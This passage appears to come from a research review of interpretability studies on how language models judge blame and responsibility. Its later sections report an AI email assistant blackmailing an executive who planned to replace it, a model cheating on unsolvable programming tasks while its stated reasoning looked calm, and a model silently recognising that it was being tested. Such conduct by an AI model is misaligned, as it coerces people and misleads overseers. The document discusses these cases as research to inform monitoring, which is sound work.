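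Yu and colleagues also wrote a rule that calculates a verdict using only the correct labels for the five dimensions. Its verdicts matched the experts' on 46.9% of the blame questions. In the supervision stories, its rank correlation for responsibility was −0.252, so it put the two agents in the wrong order more often than the right one. The rule may be a bad one, but it's also true that none of the five dimensions records which person made the mistake, which is presumably the first thing an expert would look at.

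Other studies suggest that agreement between models and people depends heavily on the question. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 19 configurations of 12 models on cases of patients whose habits, such as heavy drinking, may have contributed to their kidney disease. Models and people gave nearly the same average rating for the patient's responsibility for the habit (4.43 and 4.42 out of 5). But the models agreed much less than people did that not receiving a kidney was the patient's own fault.

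The models' ratings also depended more than people's on what the patient could have known. The models rated patients much less responsible if they neither knew the risks nor could easily have found out, but rated those who could easily have found out about the same as those who knew. People's ratings barely changed across the three conditions. The models' pattern fits Yu and colleagues' definition of foreknowledge, which includes what an agent should have foreseen.

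Models seem to give less weight than people do to what an agent could have done. In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues asked three OpenAI models about pairs of contestants trying to lift a box. Suppose the box weighs 7. One contestant can exert a force of 10 but uses only 20% of that strength, while the other can exert 4 and uses 50%. Each contributes a force of 2, so the lift fails, and only the stronger contestant could have made it succeed by trying harder. In cases like this, people blame the stronger contestant more, but the models blamed both about equally. The models' ratings correlated with people's at −0.11 to 0.46 for blame, and at 0.79 to 0.90 for credit after a successful lift.

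In *Actual or counterfactual?*, a follow-up with ten models, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues found that larger models' judgments of blame were closer to people's, although most still relied mainly on the force each contestant had exerted. Whether someone could have prevented a failure is a question of controllability, the dimension on which Yu and colleagues had their weakest steering results. The parallel is only suggestive because the tasks differ so much.

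Models' verdicts on forum posts also depend on how the story is told. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested four models on 2,939 posts from the same forum. Small edits, such as changing a trivial detail, altered 7.5% of the verdicts, but retelling the post in a neutral first-person or third-person voice altered 24.3%. When the researchers asked for verdicts in three different formats, models gave the same answer in all three only 35.7% of the time. The third-person rewriting by Yu and colleagues may therefore have changed some of the verdicts a model would have given on the original posts.

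The gender of the people involved also affects verdicts. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) changed only gender in such posts and found that 64% to 73% of the resulting changes in verdict favoured women, depending on the model. Yu and colleagues chose names and genders at random in their controlled stories, so gender should not help a probe, though it may explain a little of the disagreement with the experts.

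### Which dimensions the probes decode

In the main tests, each model reasoned step by step before giving its verdict. Yu and colleagues read the hidden state just before the model wrote "high", "medium", "low" or "no". They trained a separate linear probe for each dimension at every layer.

They tested the probes for the controlled stories on types of scenario that were not in the training data, and the probes for the forum stories on a random tenth of those stories, also held out of training. The plotted decodability scores combine both kinds of test, so a score near 90% does not measure performance on unfamiliar types of scenario alone.

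Some dimensions can also be varied more freely than others. In the controlled stories, an agent's role always determines whether the agent has a duty to prevent the harm. For example, a parent has this duty in every version of the family story. The table lists the main results and the number of stories, out of 472, in which the researchers could vary each dimension without changing the roles.

| Dimension | Stories where it can vary | Decoding | Steering |
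|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | 400 | Near 90% in the three larger models | Passes in all five models at 60% and 80% depth |
| Obligation | 0 | Near 90% in the three larger models | Passes in all five models at 60% and 80% depth |
| Foreknowledge | 472 | Weaker, especially in the two smallest models | Passes for both tasks in the Llama models, for responsibility only in the Qwen models |
| Voluntariness | 0 | Varies between models | Passes at some middle layers in every model |
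| Controllability | 152 | Varies between models | Passes least often |

Obligation is oddly easier to decode than foreknowledge, even though obligation never varies within a role and foreknowledge can vary in every story. Perhaps the obligation probe detects "parent", "supervisor" or a general sense of who is in charge. Leaving out whole scenario types would not prevent this, because a probe trained to detect advisors and managers may well detect parents too. Voluntariness also depends entirely on role but was less consistently decodable, so dependence on role does not guarantee a high score.

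The forum stories help somewhat here, because human annotators labelled each agent's duties individually, but Yu and colleagues do not report how often the annotators agreed. The best test would use swimming-pool stories with a parent who has handed over to someone else and a supervisor who is off duty. Intention is less open to this objection, because the same person in the same role acts deliberately in some versions and not in others.

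The text-only control does little to rule out roles as an explanation. Its classifier is given the story but not the question, which names the agent. Suppose two of the three agents in every version of a story have a duty. The classifier has to give the same answer for all three agents in a version. If it answers "yes" for 60% of the versions, it is right about 60% of the agents with a duty and 40% of those without one, so its balanced accuracy is (60% + 40%)/2 = 50%. Any other share of "yes" answers also gives 50%.

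The classifier can do better when it compares different templates, and in the forum stories, which have only one agent to judge. But on obligation in the controlled stories, a probe could beat it mostly by detecting which agent the question is about, because the classifier's input does not include the question. Even so, the classifier was not consistently worse than the probes in the two smallest models. Adding the question to its input would be an easy improvement.

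Two other controls came out as Yu and colleagues hoped. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored close to 50%, and probes that received only 64 random combinations of the numbers in each hidden state generally did worse than the full probes. The second comparison is less informative because 64 combinations can still carry much of the original information.

### One question through the steering test

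Yu and colleagues tested whether a direction affects the verdict by shifting the hidden state along it by a distance of 8, at the same point where they had trained the probes. They did this at five depths in each model, from 20% of the way through the layers to the last layer. The model then gave its verdict immediately and could choose only from the four labels.

Suppose the question is how much to blame the soldier, and the model normally answers "medium". The researchers number the labels from 0 for "no" to 3 for "high", so this answer is a 2. They push the hidden state towards more obligation and, separately, towards less. They repeat both pushes with a random direction and with a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels. The answers might look like this:

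| Push | Obligation | Random direction | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards more | high (3) | medium (2) | medium (2) |
| Towards less | low (1) | medium (2) | low (1) |

Compared with the model's normal answer, the obligation direction raises the verdict by 1 when it should rise and lowers it by 1 when it should fall, so the question counts as a success. It also counts as a success against the random direction, which changes nothing. It counts as a failure against the shuffled-label direction, because both directions lower the verdict to "low" and a tie does not count as a success. If the model had normally answered "high", the researchers would have tested only the downward push, since the verdict could not rise further. If it had normally answered "no", they would have tested only the upward push.

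The researchers then count the successes over all the questions. A direction passes at a given depth if its success rate is significantly above one half in each of the three comparisons, with p below 0.01. With 3,800 questions, roughly the number for each task, a success rate of about 52% is enough, whereas 100 questions would require 63%. The calculation treats the questions as independent, although several often concern the same story, so a result just above the threshold would be less certain than its p-value indicates.

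The test is strict enough that a direction would fail even if it changed 45% of the verdicts correctly and none the wrong way. Failing it therefore doesn't show that a dimension has no effect, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

Each depth has 50 settings, from five models, five dimensions and two tasks. Six passed at 20% depth, 33 at 60% and nine at the last layer. At 60%, intention and obligation passed on both tasks in every model, which accounts for 20 of the 33 passes. The other three dimensions passed in 13 of their 30 settings. Tak and colleagues were also able to steer emotions in the middle layers, which makes it more plausible that models combine such information there.

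Most dimensions were decodable above chance in the middle and later layers, including many for which steering failed the test. *Decoded but Unused* (2026) examines the same difference between what a network represents and what affects its answer. It compares pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B on a hundred moral dilemmas.

### Passing without ranking anyone

Llama-3.2-1B passes the steering tests for both intention and obligation, but its blame rankings have almost no relation to the experts'. The rank correlation was 0.011 with the step-by-step prompts used in those tests. Both results can be true because the tests check only whether steering changes the model's verdict, not what the verdict normally depends on.

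Llama-3.2-1B may represent duty and use it in a way that happens not to match the experts, but a simpler explanation is that the direction acts on the answer itself. The model calculates the scores for its next word straight from the last layer's hidden state, so no later layer can turn an appraisal into a verdict. A push that changes the verdict at the last layer must therefore act almost directly on the choice between "high", "medium", "low" and "no".

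Llama-3.2-1B has several passes at the last layer, so at least some of its directions favour particular answers. The other models have fewer, which is mild evidence that their directions are different. The evidence is only mild because hidden states usually have larger norms in later layers, so a push of 8 is relatively smaller there.

Yu and colleagues did not remove each direction's overlap with the verdict. This omission matters more because the pass rule favours directions that change nearly every verdict. A real obligation direction should matter more for some agents than others, because in the path model obligation matters only when the agent did not bring about the harm intentionally.

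About 71% of the questions concern agents who acted deliberately. If deliberate action were enough to put an agent on the intentional branch, an obligation direction that worked exactly as the path model describes could change at most 29% of the verdicts and would fail the test. The true limit is higher because many of these agents did not intend the harm, but a direction that makes every verdict harsher has no such limit. Passing the test for obligation is therefore no evidence for the path model, and a very broad effect would count against it.

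Researchers could use the same data to look for the fork by calculating the effect of steering obligation separately for intended and unintended harms. They would first need to label whether the agent intended the harm, because the existing intention label covers only the act. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach leaves interactions between the dimensions largely unexplored.

The controllability results are some evidence that picking up some of the verdict is not enough for a probe to pass. Agents who could have prevented a harm generally deserve more blame than those who could not, so a controllability probe should also pick up some of the verdict, yet controllability passed least often. Something therefore distinguishes intention and obligation from the rest. These two appraisals may matter more to the models' judgments, or their probes may have detected the verdict better,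 for instance because the models' verdicts follow role and deliberate action more closely than practical control. Subtracting a verdict probe along with the other four would help to decide between these explanations.

The random and shuffled-label directions rule out only a cruder explanation, that any push of this size would have the same effect.

Interventions that don't target a model's appraisals of the agent can also increase blame. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), steering models towards anger tended to increase blame and recommended punishment in legal stories when the models reasoned before answering. Without that reasoning, the effect weakened, disappeared or reversed in some models. Harsher verdicts alone therefore don't show whether an intervention changed the model's view of the agent or something more like its mood.

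The results for foreknowledge are hard to reconcile with the findings in people. Whether an agent could foresee the harm affects people's ratings of blame more than their ratings of responsibility. In the Qwen models, steering foreknowledge passed for responsibility but not for blame. This difference may be small, since a setting with 51% success fails and one with 53% can pass. Yu and colleagues report only which settings passed, and success rates for each setting would make such comparisons much easier to interpret.

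Causation is not among the five dimensions. Yu and colleagues treat it as part of each story's background, but it may affect the intention results. An agent who did nothing cannot have deliberately performed the main action, so a probe for intention could gain some accuracy by detecting who acted. Steering along the probe's direction might then raise blame by making the agent seem more of a cause. Controlling for causation is important because, as Malle and colleagues point out, intention is irrelevant to blame if no agent caused the event. Researchers could train a sixth probe to detect how much each agent contributed to the event, then subtract its direction like the others.

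### Before the model starts to reason

To check that the probes were not just detecting the model's written reasoning, Yu and colleagues repeated the tests at the last token of the prompt. Balanced accuracy, averaged over models, dimensions and layers, was 73.8% at that token and 71.1% just before the verdict. Four of the five models had higher averages at the earlier point. The exception was Qwen3-8B, whose probes for voluntariness, foreknowledge and controllability improved after the reasoning.

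This addresses the concern about written reasoning well, because the models have extracted much of the relevant information from the story by the time they finish reading the question. It addresses the concern about the verdict less well. The prompt has by then specified which agent to judge and which labels to choose from, so a model may already favour "high". The result also does not rule out the role explanation, since the roles are in the story from the start.

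Steering at the earlier point is a harder test, because its effect on the answer has to last through all the reasoning that follows. Some directions still passed, particularly in the Llama models, but the passes were spread unevenly across models, dimensions and layers. Yu and colleagues conclude that the influence is not confined to the moment of answering, but they do not claim to have found a stable mechanism that operates throughout the reasoning. This seems right. The effect may fade over a long text, or the model may correct for it when it returns to the facts of the story.

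The model's reasoning could help identify what an early push changes. If pushing along the obligation direction makes the model write more about the soldier's duty to the workers before it reaches a harsher verdict, the direction is probably related to duty. If the model writes the same analysis but answers "high" instead of "medium", the push more likely acted on the answer.

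## What these readings can explain about a moral verdict

If researchers had a probe for each appraisal that passed every test so far, they could use the probes' readings to help explain a verdict that looks wrong. A reading is one probe's output for one agent in one story.

Uma sprayed weedkiller after reading on the label that it was safe for pets. If a model answers that she deserves high blame for the dog's illness, it may have missed that the product was labelled safe, or it may have registered her ignorance and blamed her anyway because the dog fell ill. A high foreknowledge reading would suggest that the model misread the facts, and a low one that it weighed them differently from most people. A good way to check the reading is to repeat in the story that the product was labelled safe, which should correct a misreading but not change how the model weighs the facts.

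When Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues asked models about failed attempts to lift a box, the models assigned about as much blame to a weaker contestant as to a strong one who held back. The models may not have represented that only the stronger contestant could have lifted the box, or they may have represented this without it affecting the blame they assigned. A higher controllability reading for the stronger contestant would favour the second explanation. Equal readings would favour the first, although the probe might have missed the difference.

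Readings are easier to interpret when compared with those from clear cases. A foreknowledge reading of 0.6 for Uma means little by itself, but if the same probe gives 0.9 for Sam, who knew the dog would fall ill, and 0.55 for someone who sprays plain water, the model is attributing almost no foreknowledge to Uma.

### When only a name changes

Changing the gender of the people in a forum story can change a model's verdict, usually in favour of women. The model might infer that a man was more likely than a woman to have acted on purpose, or it might infer the same intention for both and still give the man a harsher verdict. Mediation analysis can separate these explanations by estimating how much of gender's effect on the verdict passes through the inferred intention.

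In an invented example, someone leaves a colleague's name off a joint report, with no indication of whether this was deliberate. The person who leaves it off is called Daniel in one version and Emily in the other, and a model rates their blame from 0 to 10. The intention reading is 0.7 for Daniel and 0.5 for Emily, and the blame ratings are 6.0 and 4.5. A researcher then shifts the hidden state along the intention direction until Daniel's version gives a reading of 0.5 and Emily's gives 0.7. The table shows the blame ratings, which are also invented.

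| Name in the story | Intention reading of 0.7 | Intention reading of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Emily | 5.0 | 4.5 |

The name changes the verdict by 1.5 points in total. Starting from Daniel's version, lowering the reading accounts for 0.8 of these points, and changing the name accounts for the rest:

6.0 − 4.5 = (6.0 − 5.2) + (5.2 − 4.5) = 0.8 + 0.7

By this calculation, 53% of the difference passes through the intention reading. But raising the reading in Emily's version adds only 0.5 points, or 33% of the difference. Both figures are correct. They differ because the reading affects blame more when the name is Daniel, so a researcher should report both.

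The name might also change the model's appraisal of foreknowledge or duty, so the part of its effect that doesn't pass through intention isn't necessarily a bias in the verdict alone. The share that passes through intention will look too small if the intention probe captures only some of the model's appraisal of intention, and too large if the probe's direction overlaps with the verdict direction, because the shift then changes the verdict directly.

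An effect that passes entirely through intention can still be unfair, since nothing in the story suggests that Daniel acted more deliberately than Emily. But that effect should mostly disappear if the story states that the omission was an accident. If the model simply blames men more, the difference should remain even then.

Researchers do not seem to have published this kind of analysis for names or social groups. The closest work concerns how sympathetically a story describes someone's conduct.

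### Framing that a model registers but does not use

*Decoded but Unused* uses 100 dilemmas from the fictional worlds of *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*, each written in sympathetic, condemning and more abstract versions. The researchers asked the model for a moral judgment and subtracted its score for "No" from its score for "Yes". In the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-4B, this difference was on average 12.18 points higher for the sympathetic version than for the condemning one. In the pretrained model, it was only 0.04 points higher. Yet a linear probe could identify the framing with 97% accuracy in the tuned model and 92% in the pretrained one.

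The researchers then compared the direction from condemning to sympathetic hidden states with the direction that separates "Yes" from "No" at the output. At layer 25, the cosine between them was 0.31 in the tuned model, 8.4 times larger than in the pretrained model. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning connected an existing representation of framing to the verdict.

This result supports the objection that a reading may be a by-product, because framing was easy to decode from the pretrained model but had no measurable effect on its answers. As with the Knobe effect, though, the pretrained model may not have been answering the question. The result also suggests that the objection doesn't apply equally to every model. In the tuned model, replacing the outputs of ten selected attention heads with their averages reduced the effect of framing from 12.18 to 5.04 points, while doing the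 same to ten random heads did not reduce it.

To address the overlap with the verdict, the researchers also took four directions that carried the framing at layer 20, made them perpendicular to the "Yes"–"No" direction, and removed them. This reduced the effect of framing by 82%, while removing four random directions reduced it by at most 23%. The framing therefore affected the verdict without acting directly on the choice between "Yes" and "No". Studies of blame would benefit from the same control, although it does not rule out that a model already represents its coming verdict along another direction at that layer.

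Framing is also different from appraisal. In one sympathetic version, the narrator attacks the outside world because every nation has agreed to exterminate his people. The condemning version describes the attack from the viewpoint of a refugee boy whose home and family it destroys. Only the first gives the attacker's reason, so a reader could sensibly judge the two versions differently. Separate readings for intention and justification might show whether the model's verdict changed because it represented the attacker's reasons differently or only because the tone changed.

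The researchers also replaced the characters' names with labels such as "Diplomat W" in 40 dilemmas. Framing then changed the score by 6.19 points, compared with 8.96 with the original names, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on recognizing the characters. This control doesn't compare one social group with another.

*Shingeki no Features*, a related study of Gemma 3 4B, reports that steering along the average framing direction recovered less than 5% of the difference in judgment. The information that affects a verdict may be spread over several directions, so an analysis that shifts only one could miss most of it. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) covers 14 models and finds that instruction tuning mainly changes the size of attention heads' effects on moral texts, not each head's share of the total. The total effect fell by 48% in Llama-3.2-1B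 but rose by 20% in Qwen2.5-14B, so tuning doesn't always strengthen the influence of moral content.

### Whether the written reasons match

A stated reason is faithful if it describes something that influenced the verdict. Suppose a model writes that Uma should have checked the product more carefully and then blames her heavily. If its foreknowledge reading was already high by the end of the question, the stated reason at least matches what the model had already represented. If the reading rises only after the model writes the sentence, the model may have worked out the point by writing it, or it may have already determined the verdict and written the sentence to justify it. Replacing the sentence with one that excuses Uma would help distinguish these cases. If the model still blames her heavily, the original sentence probably didn't determine the verdict.

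*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) examines how a model's moral reasons change as it writes. GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reasoned about 1,200 scenarios in four steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical frameworks, based on how much the step relied on duties, consequences, character or two kinds of social agreement. The framework with the most points changed from one step to the next 55.4% to 57.7% of the time, and only 16.4% to 17.8% of responses kept the same one throughout.

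A switch can reflect only a modest change in emphasis, because the leading framework often received only about 35 of the 100 points. Switching is also not clearly a fault, since in a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, forcing a model to use a single framework in its step-by-step reasoning lowered its accuracy from 60.8% to 53.4%.

Huang and colleagues trained probes to predict the mix of frameworks from the hidden state at the end of each step. The best layer was 63 of 81 in Llama, where the probe's error was 22.2% lower than that of a baseline that used only the step number, and 17 of 81 in Qwen, where it was 16.8% lower. These improvements are fairly small, and the probes may only be detecting what the model has already written.

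The steering results were inconclusive. The researchers took the difference between the average hidden states for responses that kept one framework and responses that switched, and added it while the models were writing. Without steering, consistent responses were more accurate than switching ones by 2.8 percentage points in Qwen and 1.3 in Llama. With steering, the gap grew to 4.0 points in Qwen but fell to −0.2 in Llama. Only the steered models used compressed weights, so compression may have contributed to these changes.

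The study's "faithfulness" score was about 0.19 out of 1 for all three models. It measures whether a scoring model considers each switch of framework justified, not whether the written reasons match the tested model's internal activity. Even as a measure of justification, the score is hard to interpret, because human annotators judged the switches logically justified 94.4% of the time.

To test whether a model's written reasons are faithful, researchers could train a foreknowledge probe on stories with known facts and steer along its direction before the model starts writing. If the verdict changes but the written reasons don't, the reasons omit something that influenced the verdict.

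### Emotion concepts in a larger study

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied emotion in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model than those used in the appraisal research. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the hidden states for each emotion, subtracted the average for all the emotions, and removed patterns that also varied in neutral text. This gave them a direction for each concept, such as "afraid" or "guilty", which they call an emotion vector.

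The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user mentions taking Tylenol, the "afraid" vector becomes more active as the dose becomes dangerous, even if nothing else in the message changes. The vectors also affect what the model does. In one scenario, an early version of the model acted as a company's email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive in 22% of cases. Steering towards "desperate" raised that rate, and steering towards "calm" lowered it.

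The relationship between these vectors and appraisals is less clear. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the vectors' arrangement with human ratings of pleasantness and arousal, meaning the intensity of an emotion. The main axis of variation accounted for 26% of the differences between the vectors and correlated with pleasantness at 0.81. The next accounted for 15% and correlated with arousal at 0.66. Neither pleasantness nor arousal captures the distinction between guilt and anger that appraisal theory attributes to agency, since both emotions are unpleasant and either can be intense.

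The remaining 59% of the variation could include agency. To find out, researchers could look for a direction with guilt and shame at one end and anger and contempt at the other, then test whether it predicts who caused the event in new stories. The test is essential because Sofroniew and colleagues expect that even a simple model of word meanings would reproduce much of the arrangement they found. An orderly arrangement of emotion words would therefore be weak evidence that Claude appraises events in this way.

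The study's emotion vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant at each point in the text, and don't continuously track each character's feelings. When a sentence refers back to a character, the vector for that character's emotion becomes active again in later layers. If appraisals work similarly, a probe for the soldier's foreknowledge may work best where the text mentions the soldier again.

### Do human categories fit?

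A model might distinguish the appraisals that psychologists name without using them separately to reach a verdict. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports a similar pattern for six moral systems in 13 models. Each system has its own direction in the hidden states, but the directions can substitute for one another when researchers intervene to change the verdict. A probe could therefore distinguish duties from consequences even if the verdict depended mainly on a more general representation of approval.

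The same could be true of intention and obligation. Yu and colleagues use psychological theories to choose their five dimensions but do not assume that these theories describe how a language model computes its answer. One could test the fit by predicting a model's verdicts on new stories from the five appraisal readings alone and comparing the accuracy with that of a probe trained directly on the verdict. If the readings predicted 60% of the verdicts and the probe predicted 90%, an explanation based on the five appraisals would leave out a good deal.

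A partial explanation could still be useful. People accuse and excuse one another by talking about intention, knowledge and duty, so a reader can check these readings against the story. A more complete account based on thousands of unnamed features would be harder to check. But readers may mistake a partial explanation for a complete one because its categories are familiar.

Steering may also put the model in a state that no story would produce. In the blackmail scenario, moderate steering towards "anger" made blackmail more common, but strong steering made the model expose the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. The effect of strong steering is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a small difference between two stories.

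The comparison between Daniel and Emily reduces this problem because it moves the intention reading by only 0.2, to a value that the other version of the story produced. Combining Daniel's name with Emily's reading could still be unusual. Researchers could check this by adding a sentence to Emily's story that raises her reading from 0.5 to 0.7, such as a remark that she had been annoyed with her colleague all week. If her blame rises by about 0.5 points, as it did when the researcher shifted the hidden state, the intervention probably imitates the text's effect fairly well. If blame rises by 2 points, the sentence must also be affecting the verdict in some other way, or the direction must be missing part of the appraisal.

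### Readings as warnings

A reading can explain a verdict only if it reflects something that influenced the verdict. A reading that reflects something with no influence on the verdict can still be a useful warning sign if it reliably accompanies a problem. For example, a monitor could alert a human reviewer when a model's intention reading for the same conduct changes with the name of the accused.

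Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary of the research on Claude, proposes monitoring emotion vectors for early signs of misbehaviour. One finding suggests that reading the model's output may not be enough. On programming tasks that had no legitimate solution, steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat more often, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. An internal state can therefore affect behaviour without leaving a visible trace, although states that arise without steering may be easier to notice.

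Other methods don't require researchers to choose the categories in advance. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct it from the description. In Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model represented that it was probably being tested but its output didn't mention this. Descriptions of hidden states during a judgment of blame might similarly include a consideration that no appraisal probe was designed to detect.

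The need for such tools is growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

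Even a fairly accurate monitor of blame judgments could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a model misreads an agent's intention in 100 of 10,000 cases, and a monitor catches 90% of these errors but also flags 10% of the correct readings. It would flag 90 errors and 990 correct readings, so only about 8% of its warnings would be right. That might be good enough for choosing cases for a person to review, but not for overturning a verdict automatically.
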